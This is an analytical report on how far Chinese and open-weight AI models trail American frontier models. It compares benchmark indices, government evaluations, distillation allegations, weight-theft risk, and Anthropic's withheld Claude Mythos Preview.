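A single release can eliminate such a lag. Google's best score in August came from a small, fast model, but by the end of September its Gemini 4 Argon had matched GPT-6 Astra on another index. In late May, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Opus 4.8, was about three months behind OpenAI's on Epoch's index. Claude Fable 5 took the record 12 days later.

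According to Epoch AI, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The 2026 gap averaged eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The four-month figure depends on a generous rule. Epoch recalculated the scores many times with random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's main score had to be higher, the lag would be six months. That is close to the seven-month average for China, where most leading open-weight models are made.

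### The US government's estimates

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, uses a similar statistical method but its own set of tests. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed much like GPT-5. The model's score on Epoch's index is also close to GPT-5's, at less than a point lower.

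DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of public maths problems. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked those that made DeepSeek look weak.

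The next leading Chinese model was closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. Z.ai had ranked its model between two newer versions of Claude in coding, which would imply a lag of two months or less, but CAISI found it significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on its private software test.

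The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar lag of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced its AI model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up.

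Whether it had depends on the task. The first two rows below come from The Decoder, and the others from *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Designing web pages (rating from users' votes) | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| Expert-level mathematics | About 39% | Close to 90% |
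| Simulated attack on a company network (steps completed, out of 32) | 17 | 28.5 |
| Taking full control of a target program (out of 41 tasks) | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so these results don't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

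On Artificial Analysis' index, Kimi K3 scored between two Claude models released 37 and 49 days earlier, which implies a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On Epoch's index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 prefers Epoch's figure because 58% of Artificial Analysis' index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, and Epoch's method accounts for how hard each test is.

Experienced observers mostly agreed with the longer estimate. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* put it at at least four months, guessed six, and added that "the months are denser now". If the whole field is moving faster, a five-month lag covers more progress than it used to.

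### Why the measures disagree

Developers choose which results to publish. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3, 24 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested cybersecurity. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the Epoch Capabilities Index using tests from a single field, such as software or mathematics, to show how the choice of tests changes a model's score.

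Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models, and Epoch AI thinks this may be because open-weight developers try harder to raise their public scores. If so, public tests make the lag look shorter than it is.

Gaps given as percentages are also confusing. Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, based on ratings from users who vote for the better of two answers. With ratings of about 1,500, that is roughly 40 points, enough for the American model to win about 56% of the votes. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, measured a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state newspaper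 China Daily, reported a record low of about 3%.

These percentages don't convert directly into months. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 scored 3% below Claude Fable 5 but was four to five months behind. GPT-4 scored only 22% below Claude Fable 5, which came out more than three years later. The percentages are small because the scale starts far below any current model.

This helps explain why the gap was 3% in October, yet *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also advanced the frontier by releasing stronger models in the autumn.

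All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. In *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post from the spring of 2026, scaling01 estimates the gap at less than two months between public models, but about six months if Anthropic's internal Claude Mythos Preview is counted. The post suggests that longer safety testing at American companies could add another month. Chinese companies may hold back models too, but they have usually had more reason to release quickly because they win users by publishing their models' weights.

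### How knowledge reaches rivals

Ideas once spread between developers mainly through published research, which is how every leading developer got Google's transformer. Companies now publish much less about their best models, although Chinese developers still describe many of their methods. This helps other Chinese companies and lets American ones adopt the best Chinese ideas.

Employees who change companies take unpublished knowledge with them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. When Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, he could not lawfully take code or documents, but he would still remember which approaches had failed. Such moves probably do more to keep American companies close to one another than to help Chinese companies catch up.

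Rivals also learn a lot just from seeing that something works. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of that reasoning and did not publish its method. About four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which scored higher than the o1 preview on Epoch's index. DeepSeek then published its method, which spared other companies much of that work.

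Open weights let a follower start from a finished model instead of training one from nothing. They also give governments and companies that could never build a frontier model something close to one. But the Chinese open-weight developers are behind the leader, so a company cannot get ahead by relying on their models.

### Distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic is not a neutral source, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much they improved the developers' models.

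Distillation can work. DeepSeek tested it in January 2025 on an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model solved 47% of the problems in an American maths competition after training by trial and error. When trained instead on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1, it solved 73%, close to R1's own 80%. Anthropic counted 20 times as many exchanges as there were examples in DeepSeek's test.

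The companies' results do not match how much they allegedly copied. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic detected, yet its June 2026 model, its best on Epoch AI's index, scored 147.8. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1%, and its April model scored 149.2. This is weak evidence against distillation as the main cause of Chinese progress, because Anthropic could not count exchanges it missed or those with other companies' models, and because the companies also differ in money, staff and chips.

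Despite a shortage of chips, Chinese developers have raised their scores on Artificial Analysis' index faster than American developers have since about autumn 2025. scaling01 thinks distillation accounts for some of this, but adds that catching up may be easier than inventing, that the index may reward skills that are easy to train for, and that the two fastest-rising Chinese companies may have been lucky.

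Kimi K3's uneven results also fit more than one explanation. A model trained on another model's answers would be weakest where that model refuses to answer. American companies block many requests about hacking, so copying could explain the poor cybersecurity results. It does not explain the poor mathematics results, because Claude and ChatGPT answer mathematical questions freely. Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", and the public evidence does not support a much more precise claim.

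The crackdown on distillation by American companies, which Ahmed lists alongside export controls as a pressure on Chinese laboratories, is a stronger test of how much those laboratories relied on copying. If Chinese models fall further behind while the laboratories' supply of chips stays about the same, copying was probably important.

### Theft of weights

A rival that stole the weights of the leader's model would have the model itself rather than an imitation. Its lag would fall to zero that day, then grow again as the leader improved.

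A 2024 RAND report defines five levels of security for AI companies. Level two should stop most professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level three should also stop criminal groups and many insiders. Only companies at level four or above should withstand most operations by the best-equipped states. Observers generally think the leading companies are at level two or three. If so, a capable state that tried hard enough could probably steal a model.

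No public evidence shows that a government has stolen a frontier model's weights, but neither the thief nor the victim would have much reason to announce a theft. The measured lags suggest that Chinese developers are not routinely running stolen copies of the best American models, because if they were, their public models would lag much less.

### If developers hid their best models

Keeping future frontier models internal, as employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed, would affect each channel differently.

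| Channel | If the leader kept its best model internal |
|---|---|
| Publication | Would mostly close, and has largely closed already |
| Staff moves | Would stay open unless employees could not leave |
| Knowing that a result is possible | Would close only if the leader also hid the results |
| Open weights | Would change little, since the leaders' best models are already closed |
| Distillation | Would close for the hidden model, but not for weaker public ones |
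| Theft | Would stay open, and the model would be a more valuable target |

A lab can keep a model private while announcing what it achieved. After OpenAI announced its Millennium Prize proof, rivals could not query the unreleased model behind it or copy its answers, but they learned that such a model was possible and could tell investors so.

Secrecy would probably help American companies more against Chinese developers than against one another. If China's lag is short mainly because Chinese developers distill American models, it would grow once the best models were no longer publicly available. Anthropic and OpenAI would still learn about each other's work by recruiting each other's staff.

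A company that never released its model would also lose revenue and experience from customers. It could make up for some of this by selling products the model helped build, and competitors would learn less from a finished medicine or a mathematical proof than from the model itself.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test of how much a lead of months matters, because Anthropic held the model back. Anthropic's employees could use some version of it from 24 February 2026. On 7 April, the company gave access to selected partners, but not the public, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

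The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic reported that it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to CAISI, it scored 57% on a test of developing attacks from known flaws, while Claude Opus 4.8, a public model from late May, scored 38%. It was also strong at general programming.

Anthropic used the time to let its partners, which included makers of widely used software, repair their products before attackers had similar tools. Its own researchers also used the model to speed up their work. On 9 June, nine weeks after the partners got access, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. scaling01 thinks this was probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos, with extra safety training.

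OpenAI caught up quickly by most measures. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos reached Anthropic's partners and 58 days after Anthropic's employees got it. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on Epoch's capabilities index. Anthropic published a score for Mythos only on its own version of the index, but scaling01 estimates that Mythos would have scored about 161 on Epoch's, with a plausible range of 158 to 166.

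The lead lasted longer in some skills. CAISI's results show how uneven the match was.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing attacks from known flaws | 57% | 41% |
| Security puzzles | 66% | 71% |
| Rewriting software in another language | 80% | 78% |
| Fixing real software problems | 90% | 81% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 93% | 96% |

OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it, so neither 16 nor 58 days is the true lead. A fair comparison would use the date each company first had a working model, but OpenAI has not published its date.

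Chinese developers took much longer. Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Mythos reached Anthropic's partners and scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, about four points short of 161. No Chinese model had reached 161 by the beginning of September. On the test of developing attacks, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32%.

In July, scaling01 extended the trend in the best Chinese scores and forecast that a Chinese model would reach 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos, with a plausible range of late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Extending Moonshot's own trend gave 23 December 2026. But these forecasts used a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which was later scored at 157.3. If Moonshot kept its pace of 13.8 points a year from that higher score, it would reach 161 in late October 2026, six and a half months after Mythos.

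A single lag figure can be misleading. Kimi K3's backward-looking lag was about five months, but the forward-looking lag to Mythos was between six and 14 months. Mythos had no effect on the first figure, because Kimi K3 was still catching up with older models.

Anthropic's lead gave its partners weeks or months to repair software and gave its researchers a better tool. But it did not give Anthropic control over anyone. OpenAI had a comparable general model within weeks, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon continued.

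The case is evidence against the idea that any lead of a few months is decisive. It is weaker evidence about future leads, because Anthropic chose to use Mythos for defence and people still did much of the company's research. A company whose AI improved itself without people might gain far more from the same 58 days. A less scrupulous company might have used the time to attack its rivals instead of helping them repair their software.

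### Signs of a growing or shrinking lag

One release can sharply change the gap between the leader and its rivals, so it takes several to show a trend. On 23 April 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, the best Chinese model was almost 11 points behind on Epoch AI's index. By 16 July, Kimi K3 had cut the gap to about five. China would have seemed to be falling further behind if judged by April alone, and about to catch up if judged by July alone.

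Evaluators could learn more by applying the same rule to each new model and reporting the gap in points as well as the lag in months. If rivals kept matching the leader's scores five months later, but the gap grew from five points to 20, the leader would be pulling away. If both the gap and the lag shrank on private tests chosen in advance, rivals would be catching up.

If a Chinese model matches Mythos before the end of 2026, China's forward-looking lag will be less than nine months. If none does by mid-June 2027, the lag will be longer than scaling01's plausible range allows, most likely because of tighter controls on chips or distillation.

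Outsiders can currently only guess how far apart the companies' best internal models are from the order in which the companies release them. Outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic, and they could record when each new model first passed a fixed set of tests, then publish the date once the model was no longer sensitive. With the same records from OpenAI and Google, anyone could see whether the gap was weeks or months.
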